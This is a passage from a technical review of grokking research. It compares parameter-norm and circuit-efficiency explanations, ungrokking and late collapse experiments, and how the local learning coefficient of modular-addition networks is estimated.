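Suppose, for illustration, that the table's squared norm grows by 0.5 per example and the rule's squared norm stays at 500. The two are equal at 1,000 examples. The table is simpler at 500 examples, where its squared norm is 250, and the rule is simpler at 2,000, where the table's squared norm is 1,000.

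The strength of weight decay does not appear in this equation. At equal logits of relative size w, the difference between the two penalties is

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\,w^{2/\kappa}\left(P_m(D)^2 - P_g^2\right),$$

and its sign does not depend on α. Varma and colleagues therefore predict that changing the weight decay will not move the critical size, although it may change how long the switch takes. This depends on both circuits having the same κ. If one circuit's norm grew faster with logit size than the other's, weight decay could shift the crossing by changing the size of the logits.

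In *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for large moduli. They consider a ReLU network with one hidden layer and all the minimum-norm settings of its weights that fit, with a given margin, a random sample containing a fixed share of the addition table. As the modulus q grows, the probability that the network gives the correct sum for nearly all the remaining entries under every one of these settings approaches 1.

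Gu and colleagues first show that about log q frequencies are enough to build the addition rule, with a parameter norm that doesn't depend on the number of training entries. This gives an upper bound on the norm of every minimum-norm solution. They then show that networks within this bound can be confidently wrong in relatively few distinct ways, so a random sample almost certainly contains a counterexample to each one.

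The theorem holds for any fixed share of the table, however small, so the share needed should shrink toward zero as q grows. In the networks that Gu and colleagues trained, the threshold fell from 33% of the table at q = 47 to 20% at q = 211, although the number of examples rose from about 730 to 8,900. The theorem applies only to minimum-norm solutions and doesn't guarantee that training reaches one.

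### Measuring efficiency

To measure the parameter norms of the memorizing and generalizing circuits separately, Varma and colleagues needed networks that contained only one of the two. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, varying the dataset size, weight decay and random seed. For memorizing networks, they replaced the answers with random labels, which leave no rule to learn. For generalizing networks, they used large datasets and checked that more than 95% of the logits' norm came from the cosine terms of the addition rule.

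Varma and colleagues then grouped the runs by the size of the logit for the correct answer and compared parameter norms within each group. The norm needed for a given logit rose with dataset size in the memorizing networks but stayed flat in the generalizing ones, as predicted. However, the norms also varied widely between seeds, and the most efficient memorizing networks reached the same logit with a smaller norm than some generalizing ones. They suggest that many circuits implement the same solution with different parameter norms, for example by using different frequencies, and that the initial weights determine which circuit the network learns.

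Random labels may overstate the parameter norm needed to memorize real sums. A lookup table for addition can store one answer for both x + y and y + x, and Varma and colleagues note that some memorizing networks treat the two orders alike. This shortcut doesn't work for random labels, so the true crossing could lie at a larger dataset size than the random-label networks suggest.

### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

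If the memorizing solution is simpler below the critical size, a network that has generalized should return to memorizing when its dataset shrinks below that size. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 questions until test accuracy reached 100%, then continued training on subsets of 390 to 1,494 questions, with ten seeds at each of seven sizes. On the smallest subsets, test accuracy fell to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%.

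As the subset size decreased, the final test accuracy fell sharply from high to near zero. The curves of accuracy against subset size almost coincided for different strengths of weight decay, as the theory predicts. The networks also ungrokked on nine further tasks, involving modular arithmetic and permutations, and for most of these tasks the transition point did not depend on weight decay.

Ungrokking is good evidence for the norm ranking because the slower learning of the generalizing circuit can't explain it. The network starts with a rule that already fits every example in the subset, and training adds no new examples that could overwrite the rule. Fitting the data therefore puts little pressure on the network to change, but weight decay pushes it toward a lookup table with a smaller parameter norm.

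Near the critical size, the two circuits need about the same parameter norm, and a network might end up with a mixture of them. Varma and colleagues tested this by training 200 networks from scratch on 1,500 to 2,050 examples. At least six showed clear semi-grokking, in which test accuracy rises late and settles at an intermediate level (83% in one run). Many others stayed at an intermediate level for millions of epochs before generalizing fully. One network, trained on 1,532 examples, reached about 55% after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. Its norm then dropped suddenly and its accuracy rose to 100%, perhaps because it had learned a more efficient generalizing circuit.

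These mixtures do not fit the simplest reading of the cost model, in which κ is the number of layers and any network with two or more should give all its weight to one circuit. Varma and colleagues leave open whether κ is below 2 in real networks. In their networks, the ratio of generalizing to memorizing logits varied smoothly over six orders of magnitude as dataset size changed, which looks more like the case with κ below 2. Real circuits may also share weights or produce different logits, both of which the model rules out.

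The critical size is uncertain by a factor of three or more. Networks that had already generalized fell to about 70% test accuracy on 800 to 1,000 examples, while a network trained from scratch reached that accuracy on about 2,000. Liu and colleagues put the threshold for their transformer at about a quarter of the table, or 3,200 examples. The critical size also depends on the network's width. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) reports a critical size of about 3,000 examples for a hidden size of 64, while a hidden size of 32 needed 4,000 for similar accuracy.

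Part of this spread probably comes from training rather than from the norm ranking. On small datasets, networks that started from a generalizing solution converged to a lower training loss than networks that started from random weights, so training from random weights had not reached the best available minimum. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical size an oversimplified concept. Their experiments confirm how each solution's parameter norm changes with dataset size and that the preferred solution switches, but they do not test whether the switch happens at a dataset size calculated in advance from the measured norms.

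### Why generalization comes late

The norm ranking does not explain the delay, which Varma and colleagues attribute to their other assumption, that networks learn the generalizing circuit more slowly. They illustrate this assumption with a simulation in which the circuits are two fixed lookup tables. Both tables give the right answers on the training questions, but only the generalizing one does so on the test questions. Gradient descent adjusts only the strength of each table, which is the product of two numbers. The first number starts at zero for both tables. The second starts at 1 for the memorizing table and at 0.005 for the generalizing one, so the generalizing table's initial gradient is 200 times smaller. The simulation uses κ = 1.2, $P_m = 2$ and $P_g = 1$. With these values, the best split gives the generalizing table eight times the weight of the memorizing one.

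| Simulation | Cheaper in norm | Faster to learn | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow generalizing table | generalizing | memorizing | test loss falls late (grokking) |
| Generalizing table made costly, $P_g = 4$ | memorizing | memorizing | test loss stays high |
| Equal learning speeds | generalizing | neither | test loss falls with training loss, no delay |

In the grokking run, the generalizing table gained significant strength only around step 2,500 and then displaced the memorizing one. With equal speeds, the norm ranking was the same but the delay disappeared. The simulation shows that differences in norm and speed are together enough to produce grokking. Varma and colleagues set the speeds by hand, so it doesn't show that real circuits differ in speed.

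Song and Ye tested the speed difference on transformers in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026). They measured how many epochs a network took to generalize on modular division and how many a network of the same size took to memorize an equivalent amount of random labels. Small networks generalized faster than they memorized and showed no delay in generalization, even when they had enough capacity to memorize the training set. Larger networks memorized faster than they generalized, and grokking began near the size at which the two times were equal.

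Across ten primes, the predicted and observed network sizes at which grokking begins had a rank correlation of 0.988, but the observed sizes were about 32% smaller. Song and Ye acknowledge that the measured generalization time also includes any time the network spends memorizing first. Why the rule takes longer to learn remains one of the open questions that Varma and colleagues list.

### What the ranking assumes about the optimizer

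Training reaches the lower-norm solution only if it keeps reducing the norm after the network has fitted its data. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove that training does this in the limit of very small weight decay λ and very small steps, under mild conditions. The weights move as if there were no weight decay until the loss stops falling. After a time of order 1/λ, they start to drift from the solution they have reached toward others with a lower norm.

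*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) trains a linear model with three weights to output 3 when all three inputs are 1, so any weights that add up to 3 fit. The weights (3, 0, 0) have squared norm 9 and give wrong sums for most other inputs, while (1, 1, 1) has squared norm 3 and adds any three numbers correctly. From every starting point, training first reached the plane of perfect fits and then moved straight to (1, 1, 1). In a deep network, this drift could stop at a local minimum of the norm, so training may not reach a lower-norm solution elsewhere.

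The drift also depends on the learning rule. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 31 with weight decay. Networks trained by backpropagation with any of several standard optimizers grokked. With feedback alignment, which sends errors backward through fixed random weights, or sign-SGD, which keeps only the sign of each gradient component, the networks fitted the training set but still had near-zero test accuracy after 15,000 epochs. The norm of the weights along directions that do not affect the training outputs shrank to between 5 and 9 in the networks that grokked and stayed between 26 and 135 in those that did not. The lowest-norm solution depends on the task and the architecture, but the networks trained with feedback alignment or sign-SGD did not reach it.

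Weight decay can also change the outcome of a finite run on a fixed dataset. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) covers 7,560 runs on the same 368 questions of addition modulo 23, with different learning rates and weight decays. In some runs the network memorized, in some it grokked, and in others it stopped fitting the training data. These results are consistent with the prediction that weight decay leaves the critical dataset size unchanged, because with weak decay a run may end before the norm has fallen far enough, and decay that is too strong prevents the network from fitting the data.

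Grokking can also occur without weight decay, though it is slower and often harder to produce, so Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete. They speculate that gradient descent also has a bias toward efficient circuits, which adds to the effect of weight decay. Such a bias would not require the parameter norm to fall, and in some networks the norm rises as they generalize.

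## Networks that generalize while their parameter norm grows

A network that generalizes while its parameter norm grows is a problem for explanations based on that norm. How serious the problem is depends on the role the norm plays in the explanation. One possible claim is that the norm ranks the solutions, with the generalizing solution needing a smaller norm than the memorizing one to give the same outputs. Another is that a falling norm causes the switch from memorizing to generalizing. A third is that the norm only affects timing, so that a network with larger weights takes longer to switch. These claims can be true or false separately. For instance, large weights could slow down learning even where the memorizing solution has the smaller norm.

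### Sparse rules, where the smallest norm memorizes

The ranking fails outright in sparse recovery, a problem studied in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (Tikeng Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau, 2025). In this problem, the output is a weighted sum of many inputs, only a few of the true weights are non-zero, and there are fewer training examples than inputs.

Suppose a linear model has two inputs and the true rule is $y = x_1$, which has weights (1, 0). The only training example has inputs (2, 1) and output 2, so any weights with $2a_1 + a_2 = 2$ fit it. The fit with the smallest Euclidean norm is (0.8, 0.4), with a squared norm of 0.80, while the true rule has a squared norm of 1. On the new inputs (0, 1), the smallest-norm fit outputs 0.4 instead of 0, so it has only memorized the training example.

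The ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, gives the opposite ranking, with 1 for the rule and 1.2 for the memorizing fit. No other fit has an ℓ1 norm as low as the rule's. However, if the true weights had been (0, 2), minimizing the ℓ1 norm would have produced the wrong rule. The recovery theorem of Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues excludes such cases by a condition on the training inputs.

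The Euclidean norm generally ranks the two solutions wrongly because the smallest-norm fit is the projection of the true weights onto the span of the training inputs, and a projection is never longer than the original vector. The generalizing solution therefore has the larger norm unless the true weights lie entirely within that span. Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues prove that weight decay alone leads to a solution that misses at least the part of the true weights outside the span. With 100 inputs and 30 examples in random directions, the projection keeps on average 30% of the squared norm. Both solutions match the same target numbers, so their norms can be compared without correcting for the size of the outputs.

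A small ℓ1 penalty produces grokking. Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues prove, under conditions on the loss near the starting point, that gradient descent first fits the data and then takes on the order of 1/(αβ) more steps to approach the fit with the smallest penalty, where α is the learning rate and β is the penalty strength. In the two-input example with α = 0.1, training from zero halves the error at every step and soon reaches (0.8, 0.4). The penalty then moves the weights along the line of perfect fits, lowering $a_2$ by 0.4αβ per step, so they reach (1, 0) after 1/(αβ) steps, or a million steps when β = 0.00001. The squared norm rises from 0.80 to 1 during those steps.

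Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues used the same α and β with 100 inputs, five non-zero weights and 30 examples. The training error fell to about 10⁻⁶ long before the error in the recovered weights fell, and across runs the time to generalize was inversely proportional to αβ. When they instead used weight decay and started from large weights, the error in the recovered weights dropped suddenly as the norm fell, but levelled off before the network had found the rule. A falling norm and a sudden drop in error can therefore occur together without generalization.

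The ranking also depends on how the network represents the weights. If each coefficient $a$ is the product of $L$ trainable factors, the smallest possible squared norm of those factors is $L|a|^{2/L}$. This gives the following totals for the example.

| Factors per coefficient | Squared norm of the rule (1, 0) | Squared norm of the memorizing fit (0.8, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.40 |
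| 3 | 3.00 | 4.21 |

When each coefficient is a product of two factors, weight decay on the factors amounts to an ℓ1 penalty on the coefficients, and the norm ranks the rule as simpler. Consistent with this, Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues found that deeper versions of the model could grok with weight decay alone. When started from small weights, these models recovered the sparse rule without any explicit penalty. The sparse-recovery problem therefore shows that rules do not always have a smaller norm, but the norm may still rank the solutions correctly in a particular deep network.

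### Rising norms in larger networks

Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues also trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of fully connected layers, on 40% of the addition table modulo 97. An ℓ1 penalty again led to delayed generalization, and the Euclidean norm of the parameters grew while the network generalized.

Growth in the parameter norm is weaker evidence against the norm ranking than sparse recovery is, because the logits can grow too. The more efficient circuit can then have the larger raw norm, so a rising norm is compatible with the circuit-efficiency account of Varma and colleagues.

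Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, argue that their experiments disprove that account. They trained one-layer transformers on modular addition and subtraction with the Adam optimizer and no weight decay. The networks generalized even though their parameter norm rose continuously.

But the norm curves that Singh and colleagues show come from networks that learned from a teacher. The researchers first trained a teacher network to generalize modulo 113, then trained a student modulo 107 on the right answers and the teacher's output probabilities. Without a teacher, a network trained with Adam on 30% of the table did not generalize within 15,000 iterations. The teacher's probabilities also change the training loss, so a lookup table of right answers may no longer fit as well as the rule, and training may favor the rule for that reason. These runs therefore show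 that a distilled student can generalize without a falling norm, but they don't show which solution requires a smaller norm.

Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained a three-layer MLP without weight decay to classify MNIST digits, using 1,000 training images. The parameter norm grew as test accuracy rose. They used squared error, which ties the outputs on the training images to fixed targets, so growing logits cannot explain the increase. However, they had multiplied the initial weights by eight, and much of the norm may have been left over from initialization rather than needed by either solution. The run is good evidence that a network can switch from memorizing to generalizing without its norm falling, but it doesn't measure how much norm each solution requires.

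According to Truong and colleagues, Golechha's earlier *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-World Tasks* (2024) reported grokking on MNIST and on IMDb film reviews outside the expected range of norms, including in runs without weight decay where the norm rose. Golechha concluded that the norm correlates with grokking but does not cause it.

*Deep Grokking* (Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi, 2024) compared MLPs of 4, 8 and 12 layers on MNIST, with large initial weights and a small weight decay. The networks grokked with 5,000 training images, and with 7,000 the two deeper ones improved in two separate jumps. For networks of equal depth, the norm curves largely overlapped across training-set sizes, although test accuracy developed differently. The feature rank, which is the number of independent directions in a layer's activations, did differ between these runs. The overlap in norm is perhaps unsurprising,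 since weight decay shrinks the large initial weights at much the same rate whatever the network is learning. The total norm alone therefore could not have predicted when these networks would generalize.

### Holding the norm fixed

Truong and colleagues tested the timing claim. They trained a small MLP on 40% of the addition table modulo 59. Once the network had memorized the training set, they rescaled all the weights by a common factor after every step to hold the norm at a chosen value. They used four norms and four learning rates, with 16 random seeds for each combination. One of the norms, 54.6, was the value at which an unconstrained network generalized.

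| Norm held at | Median steps to generalize, learning rate 0.001 | Median steps to generalize, learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 54.6 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 62.8 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 71.0 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

Raising the norm by 53% lengthened the time to generalize 19-fold at the lower learning rate and 29-fold at the higher one. An eightfold change in the learning rate changed that time by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2. In a finer sweep of ten norms, each increase equal to 10% of the unconstrained value roughly doubled the delay, except at the highest norm, where the delay grew by less. Every run in that sweep generalized, whereas a few runs at the highest norm in the first experiment had not generalized after 30,000 steps.

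The control runs suggest that the rescaling itself did not cause the effect. Holding the norm at 54.6 required the same rescaling at every step but caused no delay. Rescaling once and then letting the norm move freely changed the median time by a factor of only 1.2 across norms from 30% below to 30% above the unconstrained value.

A larger norm could also slow training by lowering the effective learning rate, which is the size of an update relative to the norm. Raising the norm by 53% divides this ratio by 1.53. Judging by the measured effect of the learning rate, this would lengthen training by about a third at most.

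Holding the norm *below* its unconstrained value sped up generalization, but by no more than stronger weight decay would have, so Truong and colleagues do not count it as a separate effect.

The experiment supports the timing claim and counts against the claim that a falling norm causes the switch, because these networks generalized while their norm stayed constant. It does not settle how the two solutions rank. At a fixed norm, the more efficient circuit produces larger logits and so a lower training loss, which means a difference in efficiency could still favor generalization.

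The size of the effect depends on the architecture and the task. In a one-layer attention model without layer normalization, holding the norm 15% above its unconstrained value instead of 15% below increased the median time to generalize from 718 steps to 73,966. Layer normalization rescales activations, so the size of many weights no longer affects the network's outputs. With layer normalization, holding any one group of weights at a high norm delayed generalization by at most a factor of about two. On sparse parity, where the answer depends on a few of many input bits, holding the norm high had no effect beyond that of weaker weight decay.

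Truong and colleagues also acknowledge that Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo found that a sparse subnetwork generalized faster than a dense network with the same norm. So even where the norm strongly affects timing, other properties of the weights affect it too.

### The norm at the moment of generalization

If the norm determines when networks generalize, unconstrained networks might all do so at roughly the same norm. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) looked for such a threshold in six networks trained on addition modulo 97, with one seed each. In the five networks of width 512, the root-mean-square weight at generalization averaged 0.0219, with a standard deviation of 0.0032. The sixth network, of width 256, generalized at 0.0695.

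Manir and Rupa emphasize a comparison between ReLU and the smoother GELU activation. An MLP with ReLU generalized at 0.0219 after a delay of 180,000 steps, and one with GELU generalized at 0.0225 after 26,000. They take this to mean that the activation function changes how fast a network approaches the threshold but not the threshold itself. However, the GELU network had twice the weight decay. With equal weight decay, it generalized at 0.0236 after 54,000 steps, so the ReLU network's delay was 3.3 times as long rather than 6.9 times.

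The five values range from 0.0160 to 0.0254, and both extremes come from transformers that differ in weight decay. Truong and colleagues found that increasing weight decay tenfold lowered the norm at generalization from 63 to 49. With weight decay fixed, the norm stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the training share rose from 30% to 65%. These results fit the idea that each training setup has its own typical norm better than the idea of a universal threshold. At the sensitivity that Truong and colleagues measured in their MLP, even a spread of 14.5%, as in the five wide networks, would correspond to a threefold difference in delay.

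Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, ran a larger sweep of 384 combinations of task, width, training share, learning rate and weight decay, nearly all with a single seed. Of these runs, 297 generalized within 150,000 steps, and Kataria recorded norms in 20 of those. In the 14 with a substantial delay between memorization and generalization, the norm always fell during the delay, to a median of 42% of its earlier value.

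The norm at memorization did not predict when these 14 networks would generalize (rank correlation 0.06, p = 0.83). With 14 runs, though, a correlation has to exceed about 0.5 to reach conventional significance, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. Kataria reports that networks whose norm shrank faster generalized earlier, but gives no correlation. Every run also used weight decay, which shrinks the norm and might speed up generalization in other ways, so this association doesn't establish that faster shrinkage causes earlier generalization.

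The full sweep suggests that the norm leaves part of the delay unexplained. Under Liu and colleagues' formula, doubling either the learning rate or the weight decay should halve the delay, because Kataria's optimizer shrinks the weights in proportion to both. In Kataria's fit, doubling the learning rate cuts the time to generalize by only 29%, and doubling the weight decay cuts it by 36% (exponents of −0.50 and −0.64). Doubling the share of data used for training cut the time to about a quarter. The formula could account for that only if the target norm changed substantially with the amount of data, but it barely changed in Truong and colleagues' networks.

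### Generalization that later collapses

Generalization reached without weight decay may not last. Prakash and Martin continued their MNIST run to 10 million steps. Test accuracy peaked at around 1 million steps and then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. They saw a similar decline in a transformer trained on addition modulo 113, from an average of 97% to 68%, though they do not give its weight decay. Both final accuracies are well above chance, which is 10% for the digits and below 1% for the addition task, although they describe both declines as a collapse to chance. With a small weight decay, the MNIST network lost only a little accuracy and then stayed near its peak.

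Unlike in ungrokking, the dataset stayed the same, and without weight decay the circuit-efficiency account makes no prediction about such a decline.

Prakash and Martin compared several measures before generalization, at its peak and after the collapse. Their main measure is the number of "correlation traps" in a weight matrix. To find these, they randomly shuffle the matrix's entries, which destroys any pattern, multiply the shuffled matrix by its transpose, and count the eigenvalues that are still far too large for a random matrix. A second measure is the exponent of the power law that describes the largest eigenvalues when the matrix is not shuffled. A lower exponent means a few directions dominate more strongly.

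| Measure | Before generalization | Generalizing | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traps, first layer, MNIST | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Traps per layer, modular addition | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |
| Mean exponent, MNIST | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Mean exponent, modular addition | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Norm, MNIST run with smaller initial weights | 17.5 | 16.8 | 27.6 |

The traps appeared with the collapse on both tasks. They indicate a few extreme weights, such as one of −14.8 in the first layer of the MNIST network, so counting them is closer to counting outliers than to measuring complexity. A few also appeared in the MNIST run with weight decay, where accuracy barely fell. The exponent moved in opposite directions on the two tasks, and on modular addition its value after the collapse was close to its value before generalization.

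Prakash and Martin include the norm among the measures that did not detect the collapse. In the main MNIST run, it rose during both generalization and collapse, so a rising norm did not distinguish them. In the run with smaller initial weights, however, the average norm was 65% higher after the collapse than during generalization. Three other measures gave no clear signal: the share of inactive neurons, the entropy of the weights, and the change in the outputs after setting 10% of the weights to zero.

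After the collapse, some first-layer weights in the MNIST network resembled individual digits, which suggests a return to memorizing. The modular addition network still had its rule, but with much stronger interference from other components. The same three frequencies still dominated the part of its logits that depends only on the error in the candidate answer, and the strongest had about seven times its amplitude at peak accuracy. But that frequency's share of the total power in the embedding, the table of vectors that represents the input numbers, had fallen from 44% to 4%.

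## The local learning coefficient of modular addition networks

Unlike the weight norm, the true local learning coefficient (LLC) stays the same when a network's weights are rescaled, so it might show whether the addition rule is simpler than the lookup table. But researchers have to estimate the LLC by sampling.

### Sampling around a trained network

Lau and colleagues let the weights wander near a trained solution w* and measure how much the loss rises. Each step changes the weights by the rule

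$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\eta}{2}\left[n\beta\,\nabla L_B(w) + \gamma\,(w - w^*)\right] + \xi,$$

where $L_B$ is the average loss on a random mini-batch, η is the step size and ξ is Gaussian noise with variance η in each weight. The gradient pulls the weights toward low loss, a tether of strength γ pulls them back toward w*, and the noise pushes them away. The inverse temperature β, usually 1/log n, determines how strongly the loss counts against the noise. This method is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD).

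The sampler runs until the loss stops rising. It discards the losses up to that point (the burn-in) and averages the later ones to get $\bar L$. The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\left(\bar L - L(w^*)\right).$$

With 1,124 training examples, nβ is 1,124/log 1,124 ≈ 160, so an average rise in loss of 0.5 gives an estimate of 80.

The formula follows from the power law that defines the LLC. Near the minimum, the volume of settings whose excess loss is below s grows as $s^\lambda$, so the density of settings at excess loss s is proportional to $s^{\lambda-1}$. The sampler visits each setting with probability proportional to $e^{-n\beta s}$. The sampled excess loss therefore has a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), and multiplying this by nβ recovers λ. This derivation ignores the tether and assumes a multiplicity of 1.

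### Settings that change the estimate

The effect of the tether is easy to calculate for a bowl-shaped minimum. A direction with curvature h should contribute ½ to the LLC however small h is, as long as it is not zero. With the tether, it contributes

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h+\gamma}.$$

This is half of the direction's contribution to the effective parameter count, with γ as the prior precision. The estimator therefore misses directions that the loss constrains much more weakly than the localizing term does.

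| Curvature h | nβ = 160, γ = 5 | nβ = 30, γ = 5 | nβ = 160, γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

If nearly all directions are as weak as those in the bottom row, the estimate is roughly nβ/(2γ) times the trace of the Hessian, so it measures flatness and halves when γ doubles.

Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting. The estimate is too low if the steps are too small for the weights to travel far enough, and numerical errors push it up if the steps are too large. In the same bowl, with $A = n\beta h + \gamma$, a step size of η multiplies a direction's contribution by 1/(1 − ηA/4), and the sampler diverges once η reaches 4/A. Stopping before the loss has levelled off also gives an underestimate.

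Measuring the LLC during training creates a further problem, because a network that is still learning isn't at a minimum. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calculates the estimate for a loss with constant gradient g, which has no basin to measure. The sampler drifts downhill, and the estimate is −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ, or about −51 when nβ = 160, γ = 5 and ‖g‖ = 0.1.

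Cai uses an alternative estimator, (nβ)² times the variance of the loss along the sampler's path. It needs no baseline loss L(w*), but a slope in the loss still biases it, this time upward, and so does the noise from evaluating the loss on mini-batches. In five networks trained on MNIST, this noise made up 77.5% of the raw variance at epoch 40. The uncorrected measure fell between epochs 40 and 100 in all five. With the noise subtracted, the measure instead reached a low point in mid-training and then rose.

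### Checks against known values

The best tests of LLC estimators use deep linear networks, whose true LLCs are known. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) compared five samplers on such networks with up to about 100 million parameters. Each sampler could reach an average error of zero at some step size, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD runs diverged at the step sizes where it did so. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, which adapts the step size for each weight, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes. It also ranked pairs of networks correctly more often, which matters more here than the exact LLC values.

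Plain SGLD estimated the LLC accurately at typical minima but consistently underestimated it at the most degenerate ones, where many changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged. If the addition rule is the more degenerate solution, plain SGLD may underestimate its LLC more than the lookup table's, and so exaggerate the gap in complexity between the two.

There is no proof that these samplers converge in such networks. The standard theorems require the gradient to grow no faster than linearly, and Hitchcock and Hoogland show that this condition fails in linear networks of two or more layers. For nonlinear networks, the available checks compare one estimate with another. In a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) found that SGLD agreed with a slower sampler that uses the whole dataset and corrects its numerical errors.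 This is some evidence that mini-batches do not distort the estimates much, but both samplers could share a bias from the tether that keeps them near the trained weights.

### The addition rule against a random table

The first comparison of memorizing and generalizing solutions by LLC came from a hackathon project, *Investigating the Learning Coefficient of Modular Addition* (Panickssery and Vaintrob, 2023). They trained single-layer networks to add modulo various primes p, and trained the same architecture on random commutative operations, which it could only memorize. Because x∘y always equalled y∘x, the memorizing networks could store one answer for both orders, as a lookup table for addition can. Networks trained on the random labels of Varma and colleagues lacked this shortcut.

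The estimated LLC of the generalizing networks grew linearly with the modulus p, at about 8p. A theoretical calculation for a single copy of the addition circuit gave 4p. The memorizing networks' LLC grew roughly as p², and up to p = 25 it matched the number of training examples, 0.8p², apart from a constant offset. At p = 25, the LLC was therefore 500 plus the offset for the memorizing networks and about 200 for the generalizing ones. The quadratic fit worsened above p = 25, which Panickssery and Vaintrob attribute to the networks being too small to memorize the whole addition table.

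These results rank the two solutions in the same order as the parameter norm does, and they also imply a critical dataset size. If each memorized answer adds about one unit of LLC and the general rule has an LLC of 8p, the two solutions have equal LLC at 8p examples, ignoring the offset. For p = 113 that is 904 examples, which is within the range where test accuracy fell in the ungrokking runs of Varma and colleagues (800 to 1,000). The agreement may be a coincidence, because the estimate extrapolates from p = 25 and a different architecture. Still, it shows how LLC estimates could predict the critical dataset size independently of the norm.

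The number of copies of the circuit had little effect on the local learning coefficient (LLC). At p = 53, networks learned between four and seven frequencies, but their LLCs were within about 10% of one another. Counting large Hessian eigenvalues instead could make a network with more copies look more complex, even though it has learned the same rule.

Panickssery and Vaintrob also tracked the estimate during training. To reduce the problem of slopes, they let the sampler move only at right angles to the gradient. The estimate followed the test loss, even though they computed it from training data alone. One reader objected that the curve did not show where generalization began, and that the falling training loss might explain the estimate's rise. This objection to the tracking result is reasonable, but it doesn't affect the comparison between fully trained networks.

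### The LLC beside the norm

If a simpler quantity tracks test loss equally well, the tracking is no special evidence for the LLC. In an online discussion of another modular addition run, where the estimated LLC again followed the test loss closely, one participant asked how well the norm would do. Another repeated the experiment, training on half of the table with full-batch updates, and found that the norm followed the test loss about as well. A third posted a very similar plot and concluded that the LLC and the norm measured basically the same thing in this setup, though not in every setup.

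The researchers defending the LLC did not dispute the result. They knew of no general reason for the LLC and the norm to agree, since the norm enters the free energy only through the prior. Their best guess was that the simpler solution happens to have the smaller norm in this task. They also pointed to transformers trained on linear regression, in which the LLC falls during some stages while the norm rises. Another participant thought regularization alone might explain grokking.

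Runs in which the LLC and the norm both fall can't show which of them matters. A better test is a network that generalizes while its norm grows. If the LLC falls in such a network, that would favor the LLC, and if it rises, that would mean neither measure accounts for the switch.

### The LLC beside the Hessian trace

Cullen and colleagues compared the LLC with flatness in the largest experiment of this kind. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons on 40% of the addition table modulo 53, with 100 random seeds and a weight decay of 0.00001. The hidden neurons square their inputs, and the loss is the squared error. At intervals, they estimated the LLC and the trace of the Hessian H. To avoid computing all of H, they averaged $v^\top H v$ over 100 random vectors v. The expected value of this average is the trace.

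Training accuracy soon reached its maximum while validation accuracy stayed low. During this delay the LLC and the trace both rose, and both peaked before the network generalized. They then fell as validation accuracy climbed. After both accuracies had levelled off, the LLC continued to fall until it reached a plateau, while the trace began to rise.

Up to the end of the switch, both measures rank the generalizing solution as simpler than the memorizing one, so in this experiment they predict the same direction of change. Other flatness measurements may give a different ranking. After the switch, the two measures differ on whether further training makes the network simpler.

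Cullen and colleagues suggest that weight decay removes unneeded structure at this stage while the remaining directions become sharper. Rescaling might also contribute. In their network, multiplying a neuron's input weights by α and dividing its output weights by α² changes the trace, but not the output or the true LLC. It can still noticeably change the estimated LLC unless the loss pulls much more strongly than the tether.

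Some of the close agreement between the estimate and the trace before the switch may come from the estimator. Cullen and colleagues used γ = 5 and nβ = 30, whereas the usual rule would give nβ ≈ 160 for their 1,124 training examples. The lower value gives the loss less weight, which makes the estimate more likely to partly measure the trace. When they varied γ and the step size on one trained model, the estimates changed by orders of magnitude. The later divergence shows, however, that the estimate doesn't measure only the trace.

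Because of this sensitivity, they kept the sampler's settings fixed and interpreted only relative changes. The rise and fall also appeared with other primes, widths, learning rates and weight decays. However, the final LLC grew in proportion to the network's width, while in Panickssery and Vaintrob's networks it rose only slightly with size. The experiments differed in both architecture and sampler settings, so it isn't clear whether the rule is more complex in a wider squaring network or whether the difference comes from the estimation.

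### Two formulas for two models

Cullen and colleagues also derive the LLC mathematically for this network, which avoids sampling altogether. Their formula for the memorizing solution assumes that early in training the first layer stays at its random starting values, so that only the output weights fit the data. With p possible answers and K hidden neurons, the LLC is then

$$\lambda_{\text{mem}} = \tfrac12\,p\,\min(l, K),$$

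where l is the number of linearly independent features that random first-layer weights can produce. They bound this value between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2. For the late solution, in which both layers have learned, they derive a generic value of

$$\lambda_{\text{late}} = \tfrac12 K(3p-1).$$

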